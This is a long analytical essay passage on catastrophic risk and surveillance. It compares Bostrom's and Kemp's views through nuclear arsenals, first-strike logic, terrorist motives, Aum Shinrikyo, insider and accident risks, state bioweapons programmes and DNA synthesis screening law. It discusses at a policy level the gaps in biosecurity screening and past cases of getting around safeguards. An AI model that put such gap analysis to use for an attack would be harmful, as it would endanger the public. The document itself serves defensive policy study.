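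The total number of warheads has fallen by some 83 per cent from about 70,000 in 1986. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them all. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, as Bostrom says, but governments decide how many to keep, and his urn metaphor leaves out that choice. But Kristensen and Korda explain that the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

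Kemp's account of incentives fits the nuclear states less well. Companies do make money from nuclear weapons. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, and Kristensen and Korda say that its backers had dismissed apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives. But profit does not explain why North Korea wanted the bomb. Fear of a stronger enemy is a better explanation there, and probably in Pakistan too. Kemp allows for fear when he writes about arms races, but a frightened government is a different problem from a greedy one, because it may refuse to disarm even if nobody profits from its weapons.

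The complaint about accountability is stronger. Kristensen and Korda find that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals, and Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing how many warheads it has. An American president may order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Voters can remove a president at the next election, but a launch takes minutes, and most of the people it would kill live in countries where they have no vote.

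### Why a terrorist bomb would be different

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, while the uranium in weapons is usually about 90 per cent uranium-235. The two main forms of uranium are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and extracting it means handling intensely radioactive spent fuel. A small group could hardly do either in secret, so it would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief.

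That makes fissile material a choke point, something scarce that a dangerous project cannot do without. Guards, seals and careful accounting at a limited number of sites protect against every would-be nuclear terrorist, including those nobody suspects. Mass surveillance would have to recognise each of them separately. It might still catch a plotter who had already obtained material, but this added benefit shrinks as the material becomes more secure.

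If a group did set off a Hiroshima-sized bomb in a crowded city, the political and economic shock would be enormous. But it would take thousands of such explosions to reach even Bostrom's threshold for devastation. One terrorist bomb would most plausibly cause something worse through a state's response. A government might mistake the explosion for the start of an enemy attack, or retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it.

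A war between nuclear powers could be far worse. The warheads now deployed would each have to kill about 300,000 people directly to reach the threshold. They might kill fewer, since many would be aimed at missile silos and military bases, and several might fall on the same target. The greater danger to the rest of the world is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, perhaps for years, and harvests would fail in countries that took no part in the war. Its severity would depend on how much of each city burned and how high the smoke rose, and scientists disagree about both.

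Extinction seems unlikely even then, because some people would probably survive in places with enough food. It is much harder to say whether they could rebuild. A nuclear war might therefore be an existential catastrophe, but a single terrorist bomb almost certainly would not be unless it started such a war.

### Why a sane government might strike first

A calculation shows how the incentive works in Bostrom's "safe first strike", his main example of a Type-2a vulnerability.

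Suppose a government expects to lose 100 million citizens if its enemy attacks first, but only 5 million if it attacks first itself, because its missiles would destroy most of the enemy's. If it cares only about its own citizens, it expects to lose fewer of them by attacking first whenever it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 5 per cent. The enemy can do the same calculation, so each side has a reason to expect an attack, which makes one more likely.

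Submarines that can survive a first strike change this. The enemy could still retaliate in full, so attacking first would also lead to about 100 million deaths, and waiting would be better unless an enemy attack were certain. Both superpowers had a reasonably secure "second-strike" force by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first.

Other ways to protect a deterrent had drawbacks. Keeping bombers permanently in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely. Hardened silos protected land-based missiles, but a country with enough missiles for its force to survive an attack might also have enough to destroy the other side's. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The Cold War might then have ended in a nuclear war that neither side wanted, even if nobody in either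 government belonged to the apocalyptic residual.

Kemp argues that arms races that continue for centuries will probably end in nuclear war or something worse. The arithmetic supports him if the annual risk stays constant. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is just under 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual risk, and governments can change it.

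### What lowers the risk

Arms limits reduce the number of weapons available for a war and can make a first strike less attractive. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and Korda report that nothing replaced it.

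Its end also removed the official declarations that outside researchers relied on. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400. The difference is almost as large as Britain's whole arsenal. China's growing arsenal will complicate any successor treaty, but an agreement between the United States and Russia alone would still cover more than four-fifths of the world's warheads.

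Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. These inspections can miss sites that a country doesn't declare. Iraq worked on a bomb in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities, and after the program was discovered, the IAEA sought wider access. Both the old and the new rules apply to facilities and materials, not to whole populations.

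Satellites can find some of what governments fail to declare. In 2021 Korda and Kristensen used commercial satellite images to identify a field of Chinese missile silos under construction. But silos are much easier to count than warheads, because satellite images can't show whether a silo is empty or how many warheads its missile carries. New START let inspectors look at the missiles themselves, and satellites can replace only part of what was lost when the treaty ended.

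Securing fissile material mainly protects against small actors. It includes improving locks, guards and accounting, and converting research reactors to fuel that is useless in a bomb. None of this would stop a state from using weapons it already has.

Changes to launch procedures might reduce the risk of nuclear war. A law could require a second official to agree before a president used nuclear weapons first. States could also take missiles off high alert, which would give them longer to discover that a warning was false. China is thought to keep the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, although Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now have up to 34 deployed. But stored weapons may be easier to destroy, and a government that rushed to reunite warheads and missiles during a crisis could frighten its enemy into attacking.

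Another option is to screen leaders. The American armed forces check the reliability of those who handle nuclear weapons, but nobody applies the same test to a president. *Who shapes global risk* cites a proposal by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann to detect malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, in people who seek power. This would be targeted monitoring of the very few people who can start a nuclear war. But whoever ran the test could easily abuse it to disqualify rivals.

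### Why watching citizens doesn't restrain their governments

These measures monitor weapons, materials, facilities and officials. A domestic surveillance system monitors everybody else for the government that owns the missiles, so it would do almost nothing to stop that government from launching them.

Bostrom concedes that mass surveillance could make war more likely by giving a government more control over its taxpayers and conscripts. It might also help remove some of the people who could stop the government. A leader who can identify every organiser of an anti-war movement has less to fear from starting a war.

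The same goes for people who reveal secret weapons programmes. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs he had secretly taken there. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. If he had been wearing one of Bostrom's freedom tags, he would probably never have got the photographs out. Treaties are easier to enforce when workers can report violations, and mass surveillance would make reporting them far more dangerous.

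Bostrom hopes that surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. Perhaps the staff of weapons laboratories could wear cameras, and foreign inspectors could watch the recordings. But that would be targeted monitoring, which wouldn't require recording the general public. It would also depend on states letting foreigners watch their most secret work, which they resist today.

His more reliable remedy for Type-2a dangers is strong global governance. An international authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and might keep some itself in case a state secretly rebuilt them. Kemp also wants global institutions, but democratic ones that spread power more widely. He considers this outcome the least likely of the futures he describes. Neither explains how to persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, but both look for the answer in relations between states,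 where surveillance of citizens would help little.

### Would cheaper technology change the answer?

Kemp's evidence comes from a world in which the most destructive weapons have been expensive, so it cannot show that they always will be. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, students would have had the same destructive power, and physics rather than good government prevented this.

Kemp's own theory makes the objection stronger. In *Goliath's Curse*, he argues that three conditions helped hierarchies built on violence grow: resources that rulers could see, steal and store; land that people could not easily leave; and "monopolizable weapons" that a small group could keep to itself. Bronze swords gave their owners an advantage partly because the metal and the skill to work it were scarce, so whether a few people control the most powerful weapons depends partly on what the weapons are made of.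 A future weapon might be as cheap as a wooden club and as deadly as a warhead, and Kemp's theory gives no reason to think that a small elite could keep it to themselves.

*Who shapes global risk* accepts that individuals may one day be able to cause a global catastrophe. But it argues that a cheap and highly destructive weapon would probably come from a company, a defence contractor or a well-funded laboratory, whose investors might be eager to sell it. Public oversight could then stop the weapon before individuals got hold of it. This is a good reason to watch such organisations closely, but oversight works only if somebody recognises the danger in time. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing an apparently ordinary paper, and a blogger explaining a few days later how anyone could use the result for mass murder. By then, controlling the laboratory would no longer contain the danger.

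Easier uranium enrichment is a less speculative threat. Lasers can be tuned to act on only one form of uranium, which might allow a plant to be smaller and use less electricity. Bostrom would discourage such research and doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for the danger. The technique still takes far more expertise than a terrorist cell is likely to have. A state that wanted to hide an enrichment plant would probably benefit first, and the remedy is better inspection.

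Someone also has to permit the technology. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant, which the company never built. Bostrom is right to worry about what such plants could make possible, and the licence supports Kemp's point that identifiable organisations decide whether to build them.

A harder problem for Kemp is that only states can do much about dangerous individuals. They guard the plutonium, arrest the smugglers and license the reactors. Wismayer quotes him as saying that people are often "better off stateless". His example is Somalia, where he says deaths and extreme poverty fell in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. But Somalia had no nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union, which broke up the same year, left them in four countries. It took working governments and a good deal of American money to return the warheads to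 Russia and better protect bomb material.

Most of Kemp's proposals would make governments and companies answer to ordinary people. He is not calling for the abolition of the state, and told Wismayer that he is no "anarcho-primitivist". One of his proposals, greater openness about the armed forces, needs a limit. Citizens could better hold a government to account if it published the number of its warheads and the rules for launching them, but publishing bomb designs would help the people whom the guards are there to keep out.

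A democratic state could therefore be strong enough to protect its plutonium without being able to watch everyone. This works because plutonium is rare and its owners know where most of it is. Guarding the materials would not work against a weapon made from things that people already have at home.

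## How dangerous are individuals and small groups?

Even if someone could build a doomsday weapon from household goods, most violent people would not want to use it. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army could hardly have achieved its goal of taking Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom by wrecking global society. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they expect to live on. Far fewer people want to end humanity than want to kill a great many people.

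### Who would want to end the world?

In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres argues that anyone who set out to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres found no major group that met both conditions. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 harmed nobody else, while Aum Shinrikyo expected its own members to survive the final war.

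Bostrom's threshold for devastation, killing 15 per cent of humanity, is lower than extinction. More people might want devastation than extinction, because they could hope to live comfortably among the survivors, though nobody has counted either group.

Torres sorts the people who might press a "doomsday button" by their motives.

| Type | Nearest documented case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 |
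| Radical environmentalists | James Lee, United States | Took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children; police shot him dead |
| Idiosyncratic attackers, with a private grievance | Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, United States | Killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, then themselves |
| Negative utilitarians, who think only the reduction of suffering matters | No clear case; perhaps the man who bombed a Californian fertility clinic in 2025 | Killed himself and injured four others; he objected to bringing people into existence |

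Torres also lists superintelligent machines and rogue states. States generally want to survive, so Torres thinks they are more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to cause extinction.

None of these people had a doomsday button, so Torres has to guess what they would have done with one. The guess is fairly convincing for Harris, who wrote in his journal about killing mankind. It is weaker for Lee, because he wanted the Discovery Channel to broadcast better programmes about the environment, which is hard to square with hoping for human extinction.

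Torres suspects the idiosyncratic attackers are the most numerous type, and hopes that advances in psychology or surveillance might one day identify them. They are also the hardest to find by targeted monitoring, because they belong to no organisation that the police could infiltrate. If such people could obtain a weapon capable of devastating civilisation, Bostrom's case for watching everyone would be much stronger.

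Torres (2023) later revised the framework in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separating what such people want to achieve from why they want it. The possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. Environmentalists with the same grievance can have different aims. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society, whereas the Gaia Liberation Front, in its manifesto, calls for human extinction. Torres also now wants to combine this approach with Kemp's account of the organisations that create the dangers, arguing that humanity has to deal with both.

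### Ambition and capability

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause a global collapse. There are no successful attempts to study, so they examined failed ones, the motives behind them, and the weapons terrorists might one day obtain. They compared routes by how strongly a group would have to want the outcome, how much skill and money it would need, and how much success would depend on circumstances outside its control. The comparison is preliminary and relies on their judgment rather than on statistics.

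They identify three routes. The most obvious is an "existential attack". They think engineered microbes are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let a small group do this directly, and even that would take extraordinary capabilities. A group might instead try to trick nuclear states into a war, but its plan would depend on frightened leaders reacting exactly as it hoped.

The second route is to sabotage something that protects humanity. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, a single sympathiser inside NASA might ruin the mission to deflect it. This would take far less skill than building a weapon, but the opportunity would exist only while an asteroid threatened the Earth.

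The third, "systemic harm", does not require anyone to want to end the world. For example, an ordinary terrorist attack might lead governments to ban research that could have stopped a later pandemic. Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider the possibility that governments introduce ubiquitous surveillance in good faith after an attack, and that authoritarians later take it over. If the result were permanent tyranny, and that counts as an existential catastrophe, the attack and the surveillance would together have caused one.

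Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will do existential harm any time soon. Several groups have wanted to, but their ambition "has historically vastly outweighed their capability". Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a group that two college students started in Chicago in 1972. It hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a small band of enlightened survivors. The plot collapsed after some of its recruits went to the authorities.

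This record is reassuring about the past, but Bostrom worries about technologies that don't exist yet, and Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that advances in biotechnology and AI could lower the barriers considerably. They still recommend targeted monitoring, with specialists in intelligence agencies or police forces following terrorist groups that have existential aims and apocalyptic organisations that have not yet turned violent. They admit that watching the apocalyptic organisations would be hard to reconcile with freedom of religion, since most people who expect the end of the world don't try to bring it about.

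### Aum Shinrikyo

Few terrorist groups have had better resources for mass murder than Aum Shinrikyo. By the mid-1990s the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and probably more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth ranged from several hundred million dollars to about a billion. It recruited science graduates from good universities, gave them laboratories, and built a factory to make nerve gas by the ton.

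Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and came to believe that the cult had to help start it. After failing to win seats in parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that it also sought a device for causing earthquakes. Its attempts to spread biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo in 1995, and injured thousands.

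There are several explanations for how little it achieved, and they have different implications for the future.

Some writers blame the way secret weapons projects work. In a book reviewed on Eukaryote Writes Blog, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes five biological weapons programmes that produced little of military value, run by Aum, the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. She argues that secrecy does great damage to complicated projects because it stops managers from checking what their subordinates tell them and separates people who need each other's knowledge. Much of that knowledge is also tacit, learned through practice rather than from instructions. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview in the West Point military academy's journal CTC Sentinel, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares this to baking a soufflé, which takes more than a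 recipe.

If the need for secrecy was the main obstacle for plotters, ordinary policing reduces the danger even when it catches nobody, because plotters have to hide from it. Mass surveillance might strengthen that effect, but fear of informers or search warrants already provides some of it.

Another explanation is that the technology of the 1990s was not good enough. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view and describes past bioterrorism as rare and "fortunately wimpy". On this view, Aum's failure is little reassurance, because better tools could make up for poor skills. An article in War on the Rocks argues nearly the opposite, that terrorists could overcome the technical obstacles only with help from a state. That seems too confident about future technologies.

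Aum also made the gas in a hurry, and it released the gas in Tokyo because it expected a police raid. The police had found chemical traces near one of its compounds months earlier, and neighbours had complained about fumes. Aum became a suspect without surveillance of the whole population, and the authorities could have acted sooner on the evidence they had.

A last possibility is that Aum never seriously tried to end the world. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected other people to cause the apocalypse and hoped to rebuild society afterwards. The attacks themselves had more ordinary purposes, since the one in Matsumoto targeted judges who were hearing a land dispute and the one in Tokyo was meant to disrupt the police. But Kallenborn and Ackerman think that Aum wanted to start a war, and its search for nuclear weapons suggests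 that Asahara had larger aims.

We can't choose between these explanations on the basis of a single case, but the cult's partial success with chemistry is evidence against the idea that it was simply incompetent. With better-made gas, the Tokyo attack would probably have killed many more people, but it would still have been tiny by Bostrom's standard.

Statistics about other attacks help only a little. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier estimates that a chemical or biological attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern held for attacks of any size, the chance that an attack would kill more than 5 billion people would be (5 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year and one in ten disasters of that size leads to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000. With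 the same pattern and attack rate, the chance of an attack that kills at least 1.2 billion people, the number in Bostrom's definition, is about 0.3 per cent a century.

The paper calls this extrapolation naive. It extends a pattern from small attacks to disasters hundreds of millions of times deadlier than Aum's attack. A contagious disease might spread to that scale but a cloud of nerve gas cannot, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher.

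### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

Aum had more money than most terrorist groups but less than most states. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to find out which kind of actor is more likely to cause a biological disaster. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of N steps, from the first intention to the event itself, and failure at any step ends the attempt.

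An actor's chance of passing each step depends on its "power", which includes money and skill. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for very weak actors to close to one for very strong ones. Each step has its own difficulty, which sets how much power an actor needs before the curve rises, and its own sharpness, which sets how steep the rise is. Power follows a power law, with each tenfold increase dividing the number of actors by the same factor, so there are a great many hobbyists and very few state programmes.

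Suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 30 per cent chance of passing each step, and one state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance. Everyone tries once, and the steps are independent. The expected number of successes in each group is the number of actors times the chance that one actor passes every step. With ten steps, the expected number for the amateurs is 1,000 × 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.006.

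| Steps | Expected successes, 1,000 amateurs | Expected successes, one laboratory | Likelier culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 | The laboratory, by 59 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.48 | The laboratory, by about 2 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.53 | An amateur, by about 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.81 | An amateur, by 111 to 1 |

The amateurs outnumber the laboratory by 1,000 to 1, however many steps there are. But the laboratory is three times as likely to pass each step, so it is 3<sup>N</sup> times as likely as any one amateur to pass all N steps. With seven or more steps, 3<sup>N</sup> is greater than 1,000, so the laboratory is the more likely culprit.

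In this example, watching individuals would address less than 2 per cent of the danger at ten steps and about 99 per cent at two. But at two steps the surveillance would have to be extraordinarily good. If it stopped 99 of every 100 amateurs who would otherwise have succeeded, about 0.9 would still succeed on average, slightly more than the 0.81 expected from the laboratory.

The model in *Who Should We Fear More* behaves in the same way. The expected culprit is usually powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most. If the amateurs had a one-in-a-million chance at one of their two steps, instead of 30 per cent, their expected successes would fall from 90 to 0.0003. A technology that makes every step but one easy may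 therefore change very little, which is why choke points are so valuable.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one stage in developing a new biological agent capable of global harm is so much harder than the others that only a well-funded programme that intended harm could complete it. He favours having intelligence agencies look for the large traces such a programme leaves over restricting everyone's access to biotechnology. This would be targeted monitoring of powerful actors. But he says he is relying on theory because empirical data are lacking, and theory alone can't show that the hard stage will stay hard.

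In an interview quoted by *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a sceptical series about such claims, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that wider access to biotechnology could make the pool of people who have it thousands or millions of times larger, and that this pool might include someone who wants to kill everyone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15 per cent, rising to 1 per cent under certain assumptions about help from AI. However, most epidemics fall far short of devastating civilisation.

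### Do motive and competence go together?

A larger pool matters only if some of the people in it are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be about 8,200 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 could master some future weapon, and willingness and ability are unrelated, about 0.8 people should have both. If the willing are ten times less likely than others to have the skill, the figure falls to 0.08. If the weapon became easy enough for one person in 100 to master, these figures would rise to 82 and about 8.

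There are good reasons to expect that people who want an apocalypse will struggle to cause one. Becoming an expert takes years of steady work, and people who do it usually gain careers and colleagues they would not want to lose. The beliefs that make someone want an apocalypse can also impair their judgment, as Aum's interest in an earthquake machine suggests. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a "silver lining" in the need for teams, because one person could want extinction for many private reasons, but far fewer ideologies can unite a group around it.

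Yet skilled people sometimes turn to violence. Kaczynski had taught mathematics at Berkeley, and Torres notes that members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, tended to be well educated and good with technology. But competence in one field doesn't always carry over to another, as with Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people in 17 years.

The handicap probably matters a great deal as long as a weapon requires long training and teamwork. It would offer much less protection if one unhappy person working alone only had to follow simple instructions, which is the situation Bostrom has in mind.

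### Insiders

An insider is an individual who can misuse an institution's capabilities. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. He could not have built an airliner himself, but his employer had trained him to fly one and put him at the controls.

The institution has already completed most of the steps in the risk chain. The amateur in the example above has about one chance in 170,000 of completing all ten. If an employer had taken him through the first eight, his chance of completing the last two would be 9 per cent.

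The best-known biological case is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17 others in the United States (Warmbrod, *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, 2023). In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, as the only culprit. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Culp (2013) complains that scientists, funding agencies and regulators reacted by playing down the problem of insiders.

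An insider is easier to find than a stranger with a laboratory at home. An employer knows who has access, and can require two people to be present for dangerous work or suspend someone whose behaviour is alarming. A panel of experts later found that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that anyone who looked for this information could have found it. Monitoring the whole population would have added little to that information.

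Insiders make it harder to separate small actors from powerful ones. The attacker is one person, as Bostrom fears, but the danger exists because an organisation built something dangerous and gave that person access to it, which supports Kemp's view. But if dangerous equipment spread to a million workplaces, screening everyone who used it would begin to look like mass surveillance.

### Accidents

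Torres thinks accidents could be a greater danger than malice, because well-meaning users far outnumber malicious ones. The 500 people with doomsday buttons were an extreme example, but the argument also works with much lower accident rates. Suppose a million people use a dangerous technology, and one of them attacks each year. If each of the others has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster by mistake, there will be about ten accidents for every attack. Accidents outnumber attacks whenever the yearly accident rate per user is higher than the share of users who attack each year.

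Even professionals make mistakes. A laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. In 1977, a strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It is doubtful that a laboratory error in the 1970s also led to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, as Torres suggests it may have, because the 2009 virus got its genes from strains circulating in pigs.

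Accidents may be more frequent than attacks but less destructive. An attacker can look for the most harmful option and try again after a failure, while a careless hobbyist causes a catastrophe only if he happens to be handling something that could cause one. Montague argues that nobody could create a new agent capable of catastrophe by accident. Even if he is right, a known disease could escape, as may have happened in 1977.

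Cameras in every workplace might catch some careless people, but safer equipment and better training would also work when nobody realises anything is wrong.

Malicious people can make mistakes too, and some who have no wish to end civilisation could still do so. Torres imagines a cult that accidentally releases a pathogen while still preparing for its chosen day, and a state that uses what it calculates are just enough nuclear weapons to win a war but causes a nuclear winter. An attacker who meant to kill thousands with a contagious disease might be unable to stop it from spreading further.

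## Could a biological attack be prevented without watching everyone?

A biological attack is the hardest case for Kemp's view that the danger lies with a few powerful organisations. An attacker needs a separate warhead to destroy each city, but a contagious germ copies itself, so the size of the disaster doesn't depend on the attacker's budget.

Biological equipment also has both peaceful and harmful uses (it is "dual-use"). A hidden hall of uranium centrifuges is strong evidence of a weapons programme, but a fermentation tank could be making insulin or beer. Keeping track of materials is also less effective in biology than in nuclear plants, where staff can weigh the plutonium and notice that a kilogram is missing, because a tiny amount of a living culture can grow into a large one.

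Knowledge also spreads. In 2005, American scientists announced that they had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA. The following year, journalists bought a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not checked them properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites both as confirmation that people could get around the existing safeguards.

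None of this shows that a lone attacker could cause a pandemic today. Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories, scientists and a lot of money, yet its biological attacks apparently killed nobody. Governments have done far more harm with biological weapons.

### What governments have done with germs

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, and expanded it soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, in 1972. It hid the expansion behind a civilian front called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the country had stockpiled tons of smallpox.

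In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two pathologists secretly kept notes and tissue samples, which later helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores. The Soviet state watched its citizens closely, but this surveillance did not restrain its biological weapons programme and helped officials cover up the accident.

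The remedies that work for nuclear weapons are weaker for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

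The Japanese army also killed thousands of Chinese civilians with plague and other diseases in the 1930s and 1940s. No terrorist group has come close to that, so the history supports Kemp's view of who has had the capability, but it is weaker evidence about who would start a pandemic on purpose. A government has a strong reason to avoid a contagious weapon because the disease could spread to its own people, while a member of the apocalyptic residual would not care about that risk.

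Governments and their laboratories could still start an outbreak by mistake. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker died of the disease in Birmingham, where she had worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS at work, and it spread to people outside. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the US Defense Department shipped live anthrax to other laboratories for years, and that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident.

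Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 began in a laboratory. The pandemic probably killed between 15 and 30 million people, at most about 0.4 per cent of humanity. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is roughly 40 times higher.

### Screening DNA orders

Governments can interrupt an attack at several points without recording what ordinary people do all day. The table shows what the law required at the earliest of these points as of late 2026.

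| Measure | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Binds buyers with federal research money, in full from October 2027 | No EU-wide duty; a law is under negotiation | Guidance only; ministers are considering a law |
| Checks on laboratory staff | FBI checks people who want access to listed pathogens | Mostly left to member states | The Home Secretary can bar a person from listed pathogens |
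| Limits on research and publication | Conditions on federal funding; no general power to stop publication | Export licences for some know-how, with an exemption for basic research | Similar export rules |
| Early detection | Doctors report listed diseases; wastewater testing is voluntary | Doctors report listed diseases; a directive calls for health monitoring of wastewater | Doctors report listed diseases; no general duty to test wastewater |

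Laboratories often buy custom DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which manufactures it. Screening these orders is a form of targeted monitoring. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that companies that screen compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

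Screening DNA orders mainly stops small actors who can't make the DNA themselves. It does much less against an insider whose laboratory already holds the pathogen, and almost nothing against a state with its own DNA manufacturers.

For decades DNA synthesis companies screened orders voluntarily or not at all. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more genetic "letters" with software that a federal agency has tested, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines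 that print DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

But the policy works through grants, so it doesn't cover someone who uses their own savings to try to cause a pandemic. NTI notes that suppliers don't have to screen orders from privately funded customers, although some may do so anyway. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

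Congress could close this gap. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening compulsory for every company that sells to American customers, and would test compliance with audits and simulated attacks. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for such a law, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make DNA. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, because firms that screen now have to compete with rivals that save money by not screening.

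*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that, under British guidance from October 2024, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order, and customers should say when a sequence is dangerous and why they need it. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering whether to make screening a legal requirement.

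The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025, partly to prevent misuse. *Closing the implementation gap* argues for a single European system of sequence screening and customer checks. Ministers agreed on one part of the Act, a directive, in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). It was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it in October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Progress has varied between countries. France regulates synthetic DNA from dangerous organisms but has not told suppliers how to screen for it, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

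Rules in these places also leave out much of the market. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and one lax supplier anywhere can undo the work of the others. Hopkins hopes that access to the American market will persuade foreign companies to adopt American standards without a treaty. That may work for large exporters, but a small firm with only local customers would lose little by ignoring those standards.

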